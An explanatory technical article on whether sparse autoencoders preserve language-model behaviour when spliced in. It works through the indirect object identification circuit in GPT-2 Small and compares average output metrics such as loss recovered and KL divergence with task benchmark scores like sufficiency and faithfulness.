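# Do sparse autoencoders preserve task behaviour when substituted into a language model?

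## Sparse autoencoders, splicing and the indirect object identification circuit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (token) of a text. To make a prediction, the language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard for people to interpret. An SAE approximates each list, with some error, as a short sum of learned directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can then examine this sum instead of the raw numbers.

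Whether a sparse autoencoder preserves task behaviour depends on how much of the information the model uses is still in the autoencoder's reconstruction. The direct test is to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and let the model finish its computation. On ordinary text, the predictions often get only slightly worse on average, but on a particular task they may get much worse. The most common task in this work is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

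### Inside the language model

The usual subject is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it takes little compute to analyse. It has 12 layers and maintains a vector of 768 numbers for each input token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Layers pass information to one another only through the stream, so a change to it at one layer can affect every later layer.

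Each layer of GPT-2 Small has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of 12 heads that run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one, and the match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to each position. The head separately computes the value, which is the information it copies from those positions. This separation matters for IOI because much of the mechanism works by changing where a few late heads attend rather than what they copy.

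The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Papers on GPT-2 Small count layers and heads from zero and write head 6 of layer 9 as "head 9.6".

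### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Single neurons often make poor units of study because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation. On this account, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap because few concepts are present at once. If they are right, a method that looks for many directions, with only a few in use on any input, might recover the ones the network uses.

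An SAE is such a method. Write $a$ for an activation vector. The encoder computes a strength for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than the length of $a$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat a$ by adding up the feature directions in proportion to their strengths:

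$$\hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ (a column of the decoder matrix), and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets that the SAE learns along with the matrices. For a sense of scale, Joseph Bloom's widely used release, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, has one SAE for the residual stream at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times the stream's 768 dimensions. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

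Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also fix the length of each feature direction, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that raising it gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

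The penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the strengths of features that ought to be on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop it altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and zeroes the rest, and the loss is then the squared error alone:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2$$

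With TopK autoencoders, the researcher sets the number of active features directly. At equal sparsity, TopK autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations more accurately than ReLU autoencoders do.

Neither loss depends on what the language model computes next. Bricken and colleagues note this about their own setup and consider it an advantage, because the features' effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that removing a unit of squared error lowers the reconstruction loss by the same amount whether the error is in a direction that later layers depend on or one they ignore.

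### The error term and the splice

Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error term, $e = a - \hat a$. Rearranged, this gives the identity that most of the experiments rely on:

$$a = \hat a + e$$

activation = reconstruction + error. It holds exactly, on every input, because of how $e$ is defined. A researcher can therefore write the SAE into the model, carry the error term along, and still have precisely the original computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this with Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, treating features and error terms alike as nodes in the model's computation graph. Their error terms hold between 1 and 15 percent of the variance of the activations. That range says how large the errors are, and nothing about whether the missing part was important.

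Splicing means leaving the error term out. With Bloom's SAE for layer 8 and the prompt about Mary and John, the procedure goes like this:

1. Feed the prompt to GPT-2 Small and run layers 0 to 7 as normal. Each token position now has a residual stream vector of 768 numbers.
2. Pass each vector through the encoder. Out come 24,576 feature strengths per position, nearly all zero.
3. Pass the strengths through the decoder to get a reconstructed vector of 768 numbers for each position.
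4. Overwrite the residual stream with these reconstructions and discard the originals.
5. Run layers 8 to 11 with their ordinary weights, and read the logits at the last position.

Everything from layer 8 onward is now computed from the reconstruction. The resulting logits are compared with those from an unmodified run on the same prompt.

An SAE can also be placed elsewhere in the model. Marks and colleagues train one for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream at every layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposes the neurons inside an MLP. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers the attention output of all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with an average of 3 to 21 active features depending on the layer. A given loss of quality means something different at different sites, because a splice in the residual stream replaces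 the accumulated output of all earlier layers, while a splice at an attention output replaces only that layer's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

### Patching and ablation

Splicing belongs to a family of experiments that overwrite part of a network's state and watch the output. The best-known member is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Take the Mary prompt and a second prompt with Anna in Mary's place. Run the second, save the output of one attention head, and insert it into a run on the first. If the model now leans toward "Anna", that head's output carried the name. Marks and colleagues write the size of the effect on some measure $m$ of the output as

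$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced.

Ablation removes a component instead of swapping in its output from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to a vector of zeros. This is simple but crude, because later parts of the model may depend on the output having its usual average value, not zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies across the set. If the set contains many sentences of the same form with random names, a head's average output no longer indicates which name appeared, but it can still indicate that a name belongs there. Splicing in a sparse autoencoder is a zero ablation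 of its error term.

Cunningham and colleagues were early to bring patching, SAEs and IOI together. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence and on a variant with a different indirect object, then edited the residual stream by the difference in feature strengths between the two:

$$a' = a + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar f_j - f_j)\, d_j$$

where $\bar f_j$ comes from the variant and $F$ is the set of features under test. Moving the output a given distance toward the variant's took fewer SAE features than principal components, the standard statistical alternative. So the features do isolate the relevant information well. But the edit starts from the original $a$, which still contains the error term. The result therefore leaves open whether the model could have done the task from the reconstruction alone.

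### The IOI task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose IOI because it uses real English and a simple rule gives the answer, which is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The indirect object (IO), here Mary, is the name that appears once. The subject (S), here John, appears twice, and S1 and S2 are its first and second occurrences. END is the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce the answer. The prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

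The names can come in two orders, and a proper test uses both:

- ABB: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to"
- BAB: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to"

The answer is "Mary" each time. A model that copied the first name would get every ABB prompt right and every BAB prompt wrong, so mixing the two rules out that shortcut.

The standard score is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name:

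$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

A logit difference of zero means the model has no preference between the two names. Because the softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John. The model preferred the IO name 99.3 percent of the time. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, get about 3.3 on their own prompts. They prefer the logit difference to accuracy because it detects small, consistent effects that don't change the model's answer.

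That measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49 percent, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored the same model more strictly, letting it continue the prompt and requiring the first word to be the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7 percent of 300 prompts. Under that rule a reasonable continuation such as "the" counts as a failure, which may account for some of the gap from 99.3 percent. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object changing hands was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Because the original model, without an SAE, is already this uneven within one task, any test of a spliced model needs to compare it with the original on the same prompts rather than with a perfect score.

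### The circuit behind the answer

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced one for IOI by working backward from the output. They mainly used path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

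| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | copies information about S one step forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | finds the earlier occurrence of the same name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | does the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | brings the signal from S2 and turns attention away from S |
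| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | pushes down the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | copies names mainly when the name-movers are missing |

The circuit's computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the end of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", read this signal and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads. This makes the name-movers attend less to either "John" and more to "Mary". They then copy the name they attend to, and they do this for names quite generally. When a name-mover attends to a name, that name is among the head's top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent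 for an average head.

The middle of this chain mostly carries the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. Wang and colleagues altered this position and the name separately in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position caused at least 88 percent of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while altering only the name caused less than 8 percent. An SAE that reproduced "John" perfectly but was inaccurate about where the name first appeared could therefore still spoil the answer.

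The layers these heads are in also determine what a splice at the input to layer 8 has to preserve. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already written their part of the signal to the last position, so the splice must preserve it there. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 have yet to run, so it must also preserve the record of the repetition at the second "John". The name-movers in layers 9 and 10 still have to read "Mary" from the position where that name occurred. These three pieces of information are in different vectors, which pass through the SAE separately.

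The circuit is a good but incomplete account. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, the model retained 87 percent of its logit difference. But when they knocked out all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over, so a small drop after an intervention is weak evidence that the damaged part was unimportant. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The account leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

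Circuits for different tasks also share many components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. At the level of heads and whole MLP blocks, zero-ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one extraction method, and by 5.4 points more under another. One therefore can't assume that damage to these shared components will affect only one task, or that it will affect every task equally.

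### Average fidelity and this task

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder preserves behaviour on every task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal sparsity while each preserves something that the other damages. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per activation. A later layer that reads the first coordinate gets half its signal from the first reconstruction and all of it from the second. The reverse is true for a layer that reads the second coordinate.

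Makelov and colleagues put SAE reconstructions into the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small. SAEs trained on IOI prompts largely preserved performance on the task, but SAEs trained on general web text, the kind people use to study models, did not. A spliced model can thus stay close to the original on average over text and still lose the ability to tell whether the book goes to Mary or to John. The open questions are how often this happens, on which tasks, and whether any measurement or training method could rule it out.

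## What average output measures record and what they hide

Most published SAEs come with a score for how well the reconstruction can replace the original activation. Researchers mainly use four scores: variance explained, splice cost, loss recovered and KL divergence. Variance explained compares the activations with their reconstructions. The other three compare the language model's predictions with and without the splice. All four are averages over a sample of ordinary text, such as web pages or Wikipedia articles.

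### Variance explained and splice cost

Variance explained is one minus the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by how much the activations vary to begin with:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over token positions $i$, and $\bar a$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the mean activation scores 0. Some papers instead report the fraction on the right, the share left unexplained. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, treat it as a secondary measure and note that it doesn't measure how errors affect the model's performance.

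To measure that effect, researchers use the model's own training loss, the cross-entropy. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Write $p_i$ for the original model's distribution over the next token at position $i$, $q_i$ for the spliced model's, and $x_{i+1}$ for the token that followed. Splice cost, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it, is the rise in cross-entropy:

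$$\Delta = \text{CE}_{\text{splice}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_i(x_{i+1})}{q_i(x_{i+1})}$$

If substituting the autoencoder raises the language model's average loss by 0.08 nats per token, the probability of the correct token falls by about 8 percent, as a geometric average over the text.

Under controlled conditions, squared error is a good predictor of how much a language model's loss rises when an SAE is substituted into it. Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. The increase in loss and the KL divergence both followed power laws in the squared error, so reducing the error by a given factor reduced each of them by a predictable factor. This relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. It also depended on the SAE's activation function. At the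 same squared error and sparsity, TopK SAEs in GPT-2 Small raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

Outside those conditions, the link is weaker. He et al. trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active features. Doubling the target barely changed variance explained, but it generally brought the loss closer to the original model's.

When SAEs are compared across models, the one that explains more variance can also raise the loss more. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* covers SAEs with eight active features in the middle layers of two Pythia models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the SAE explained 81 percent of the variance and raised the loss by 66 percent. In the 410-million-parameter model, it explained 96 percent and raised the loss by 76 percent. The larger model's activations varied about 18 times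 as much, so a larger error was still a smaller fraction of the variance. These SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, and the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlap. With 32 active features and 100 million tokens, the loss rose by only 10 percent in the smaller model and 8 percent in the larger one. The log therefore shows that an SAE can explain 96 percent of the variance and still badly damage the model, but not that SAEs get worse as models grow. A few massive activations can inflate the score further. One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of all variance, yet missed 33 percent of the variance outside the single dominant direction.

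### Loss recovered and its baseline

A splice cost is hard to judge on its own, because 0.08 nats might be a lot or a little. Many papers therefore rescale it against the damage from removing the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{splice}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

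A score of 1 means the splice did no damage on average, 0 means it did as much damage as the ablation, and a negative score means it did more. The ablation method varies between papers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with zeros, while *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the mean activation over the dataset.

The choice changes the score for one and the same SAE. Here is an illustrative case with made-up but plausible numbers. The original model has a loss of 3.1 nats, zero ablation raises this to 10, and the splice cost is 0.08. Loss recovered is then

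$$1 - \frac{0.08}{10 - 3.1} = 98.8\%$$

Mean ablation usually raises the loss less, so suppose the loss rises only to 7.1. The same SAE, which still adds 0.08 to the loss when spliced in, now scores $1 - 0.08/4.0 = 98.0$ percent. The apparent shortfall has grown from 1.2 to 2.0 points, although neither the SAE nor the spliced model has changed.

The denominator of loss recovered also depends on where the SAE is spliced in. Zeroing one attention output usually does far less damage than zeroing the residual stream, and may raise the loss by only, say, 0.2 nats. A splice that raised the loss by 0.08 nats would then have a loss recovered of 60 percent. Even neighbouring layers of the residual stream can differ enough to reverse a ranking. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE for each of the 16 layers of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Splicing in the SAE raised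 the loss by 0.078 nats at layer 0 and 0.099 at layer 1, yet loss recovered was slightly higher at layer 1, at 0.987 compared with 0.986. Those figures imply that zero ablation raised the loss by roughly 5.6 nats at layer 0 and 7.6 at layer 1, so the larger denominator at layer 1 more than offset the greater damage from the splice.

A high zero-ablation loss also puts nearly all SAEs' scores near the top of the scale. In the illustrative case, an SAE could raise the loss by 0.69 nats, which halves the geometric mean probability of the correct token, and still recover 90 percent of the loss. Gao and colleagues objected to the zero baseline for this reason in 2024. When they spliced a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss.

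They preferred to measure how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one, which was about 10 percent of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4. The two figures describe the same splice but look so different because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

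Converting loss into equivalent training compute gives an intuitive unit and doesn't depend on the model's loss when the residual stream is set to zero. But it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, which few people outside the developer have, and it still reflects only average loss. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably be somewhat worse at most things, while a model with an SAE spliced in might have the same loss but be nearly intact on most text and useless on some of it. The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one SAE in one model from an early stage of the work.

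### KL divergence and errors that cancel

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole distributions:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p_i(v) \log \frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The logarithm is the same as in the formula for splice cost. Splice cost evaluates it at the token that actually followed, while KL averages it over every possible token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. If the original model had written the text itself, the two would agree in expectation. On text by people they can differ a great deal, because the original model's predictions are imperfect and the splice may happen to correct some of them.

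The change in cross-entropy at a position can be positive or negative, so changes at different positions can cancel out in the average. KL can't cancel this way because it is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at another, and the spliced model swaps these probabilities. The loss rises by 0.69 nats at the first position and falls by 0.69 at the second, so the splice cost is exactly zero even though both predictions have changed substantially. KL does reflect the changes, since it is at least 0.14 nats at the first position and 0.13 at the second. Some researchers train SAEs directly on KL, which they call end-to-end training.

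ScopeSAE is the most striking recent case of the two measures disagreeing. An ordinary SAE reads one fixed layer. Zeng and colleagues instead choose a layer for each token, using gradients to estimate which layer's state contributes most to the prediction. A single SAE learns to reconstruct the chosen states, and its output goes back into the model at the layer each state came from. With 64 active features, the results in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were as follows (RouteSAE is an earlier method in which a small trained network picks the layer):

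| SAE | Splice cost (nats) | KL, as published |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder then tuned to reduce KL | +0.07 | 98 |
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 |

With ScopeSAE spliced in, the model predicted the text better than the original did, so the splice cost is negative and loss recovered is 1.03. ScopeSAE is easily the best of the group by loss recovered, but by KL it is much further from the original model than TopK or RouteSAE. The KL values are probably sums over 512-token sequences, given the averaging function that Zeng and colleagues describe for the tuning step. If so, they correspond to about 0.97 nats per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for TopK.

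Zeng and colleagues also split the text by whether the original model's top prediction was right. ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.438 nats where the prediction was right and raised it by 0.144 where it was wrong. These changes partly cancel in the average, as in the two-word example, and they suggest that the splice makes the model more confident in predictions it already favoured.

The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could leak information about the answer. When the researchers used the model's own top guess instead, splicing in the SAE still lowered the loss by 0.206. They attribute the improvement to the SAE discarding mostly the part of the activation at right angles to the direction that affects the prediction. Adding that part back raised the loss by 0.33 nats.

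They interpret the high KL as a sign of sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction. That may well be right, but sharper predictions still differ from the original model's, which matters to anyone using the SAE to study that model. The tuning experiment also suggests that the improvement in loss depended on this difference. When they retrained only the decoder to match the original model's outputs, KL fell by four fifths and the improvement disappeared.

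The two measures can also disagree when every splice harms the model. Ognev and colleagues compared several ways of training one set of features for four models at once. On OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, the crosscoder method recovered slightly more loss than SPARC (0.937 vs. 0.933) but had a worse KL (0.569 vs. 0.522 nats). Such a small difference in loss recovered is therefore weak evidence about which spliced model is closer to the original.

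### Typical levels in 2026

Papers from 2026 give a fair idea of current levels, though they differ in models, layers and numbers of active features. The figures below are for ordinary SAEs, each trained on a single model.

| SAEs | Active features | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan, middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B | 64 | 0.996 and 0.9996 | – | – | – |
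| Zeng and colleagues, all layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 64 | – | 0.07 to 0.39 | 0.945 to 0.989 (zero ablation) | – |
| Ognev and colleagues, late layers of four models with about one billion parameters | 128 | 0.81 to 0.87 | – | 0.94 to 0.97 (mean ablation) | 0.19 to 0.40 |

The two rows aren't comparable on variance explained, because massive activations inflate the figure in the first row, while Ognev and colleagues found no massive activations at the layers they used. Their SAEs recover at least 94 percent of the loss, but the KL divergence still averages 0.19 to 0.40 nats per token. That is more than in the two-word example above, where the splice halved the probability of one correct word and doubled that of another.

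Users of a published SAE can't always look these numbers up. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a large open release of 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models. Its account of the training gives the width and number of active features for each SAE but none of the four measures. Anyone with the weights can compute them, which is a large part of their appeal. Splice cost and KL need only a sample of text and two runs of the model over it. Nobody has to write prompts, decide what counts as a correct answer or understand how the model does any particular task.

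Researchers can also use these measures to compare SAEs if the model, site, text and sparsity are the same. Gao and colleagues' power law depends on such comparisons, and developers can use them to choose between training methods without first deciding which tasks matter.

Average output measures are also good at exposing severe damage. During training, SPARC selects features using all four models in Ognev and colleagues' study together. When the researchers let each model select features alone, as someone studying a single model would, loss recovered stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 in three of them but fell to 0.325 in Google's Gemma-3-1B, where KL reached 4.5 nats per token. Those scores are enough to reject the Gemma reconstruction without a task benchmark. A poor average score is good evidence that an SAE is unfit for most purposes, but a good score is harder to interpret.

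### A task that is one token in 10,000

Return to the illustrative model with a splice cost of 0.08 nats and a loss recovered of 98.8 percent. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to a particular task, and that the splice costs those tokens a further 2 nats each. The average changes by

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2 = 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

Splice cost goes from 0.0800 to 0.0802, and loss recovered is still 98.8 percent.

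For the task itself, an increase of 2 nats in the loss is large, because it divides the probability of the correct answer by about 7.4. In IOI, GPT-2 Small gives the correct name an average probability of 49 percent and prefers it to the other name by about 35 to 1. On a prompt with exactly those values, the correct name, "Mary", would have 49 percent and "John" 1.4 percent. An increase of 2 nats would reduce "Mary" to less than 7 percent. If all the missing probability went to "John", "John" would have 44 percent, and the model would clearly favour the wrong name.

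A small increase in average loss can hide severe damage to many tasks. Splicing in a sparse autoencoder would raise the average loss by 0.08 nats if the loss rose by 2 nats on 4 percent of tokens and didn't change on the rest. Those tokens could cover 400 separate tasks, each making up 0.01 percent of all tokens, and every one would be badly damaged. The average would also rise by 0.08 nats if the loss rose by that amount on every token, but then no task would suffer much.

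Average KL divergence avoids cancellation between tokens because KL is never negative, but it can still hide damage to a rare task. If the task accounts for one in 10,000 tokens and substituting the autoencoder adds 2 nats of KL on those tokens, average KL rises by only 0.0002 nats. Average KL does limit the possible damage to any one task, but the rarer the task, the higher the limit, and for a task this rare it is far too high to be useful.

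Sampling makes this problem worse. Ognev and colleagues, who acknowledge that averages over a corpus give little weight to behaviour on rare tokens, measured the effect of splicing on 160 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 41,000 tokens. A task that accounts for one token in 10,000 would supply about four of these. Zeng and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which would include about 1,000 from the task. Even so, if the change in loss varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of the average would be about 0.00016 nats, almost as large as the effect.

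More text would shrink that uncertainty, but it would not show which tokens the model predicts less well. That requires scoring the task's tokens separately, and writing prompts for the task takes much less text than looking for examples in ordinary text. A thousand IOI prompts supply as many answers as 10 million tokens of text in which the task occurs at this frequency.

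## How a task benchmark scores a substituted model

Each prompt in a task benchmark has a known right answer and, usually, a known wrong one. The researcher runs the original model on every prompt, runs it again with the SAE's reconstruction substituted in, and compares the answers. The result depends on the SAE and on how the researcher picks the wrong answers, averages over prompts and removes the error term.

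### Prompts and answers

Makelov and colleagues build their IOI prompts from three sentence templates, 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. They train on two of the templates and half the words, and test on the third template and the other half. Without that split, an SAE trained on IOI prompts could score well just because its training data included the test sentences.

The original model must also be able to do the task, or the benchmark can't measure whether the substitution harms performance. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 92 percent of IOI prompts right but no more than 10 percent of the benchmark's arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

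The choice of wrong answer partly defines the task. If the wrong answer is "John", the model has to identify which name occurred twice. If it is "Anna", a name that doesn't occur in the prompt, a model with no preference between Mary and John would still pass. A splice that destroyed the information about which name was repeated could therefore fail the first test but pass the second.

Accuracy also depends on whether the right name must rank above only the other name or above every other token. On Makelov and colleagues' test prompts, it ranks above the other name about 99 percent of the time and above every other token about 91 percent of the time. A splice that made the model more likely to continue with "the" would lower the second figure and might leave the first unchanged.

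### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues use two scores based on the logit difference, written LD below. Sufficiency is the average logit difference with the reconstruction in place, divided by the original average:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LD}(a \leftarrow \hat a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}\big]}$$

A score of 1 means the average is unchanged. The splice is applied to whole groups of attention heads with the same role, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because replacing a single head often has too small an effect to measure.

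Necessity reverses the experiment. The researcher removes the reconstruction and keeps the error term, adding it to the average activation over the task's prompts:

$$a \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat a)$$

If the error term contains nothing useful for the task, the model should now do as badly as it does under mean ablation. The score measures how close it comes to that:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{error kept}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{mean-ablated}}\big|}{\big|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{mean-ablated}}\big|}$$

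where each LD is an average over prompts. Suppose the original logit difference is 3.3, mean ablation reduces it to 0.3, and keeping the error term leaves it at 1.8. Necessity is then 1 − 1.5/3.0 = 0.5, so the error term alone can still support half of the effect.

Sufficiency and necessity can differ because later layers don't always respond in proportion to the signal they receive. Attention in particular can switch quite sharply from one token to another. If the response were proportional, and mean ablation reduced the logit difference to zero, a reconstruction with 60 percent of the signal would score 0.6 on both. But suppose the model needs some minimum share of the signal to answer correctly, and the reconstruction has 60 percent of it and the error term 40 percent. If the minimum is 30 percent, either part alone is enough, so sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0. If it is 80 percent,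 neither part alone is enough, so sufficiency is 0 and necessity is 1.

Necessity can therefore be high even when the spliced model can't do the task at all, so it is sufficiency that measures whether the splice preserves the behaviour. A high sufficiency score doesn't rule out a complete second copy of the information in the error term, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain or control the behaviour through the features alone.

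Sufficiency also has a weakness, because it sets zero at a logit difference of zero rather than at the result of an ablation. At a site where mean ablation only reduces the logit difference from 3.3 to 2.0, an SAE that returned the same average vector for every prompt would score 0.61 without transmitting any information about the names. Readers need the mean-ablated score to tell whether 0.61 is good.

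### Faithfulness and completeness

Circuit researchers use a score that includes this correction. In Marks and colleagues' graphs of features and error terms, a circuit $C$ is a selection of nodes. They set every node outside the circuit to its average value at that token position, measure the model's average preference for the right answer, $m(C)$, and compute

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

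Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the averages and 1 if it matches the full model. Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \text{faithfulness}(M \setminus C)$$

Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. The full model is trivially faithful, so researchers also want the circuit to be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which is to rank the nodes by estimated effect on one set of prompts, keep the top $k$, and plot both scores against $k$ on a second set.

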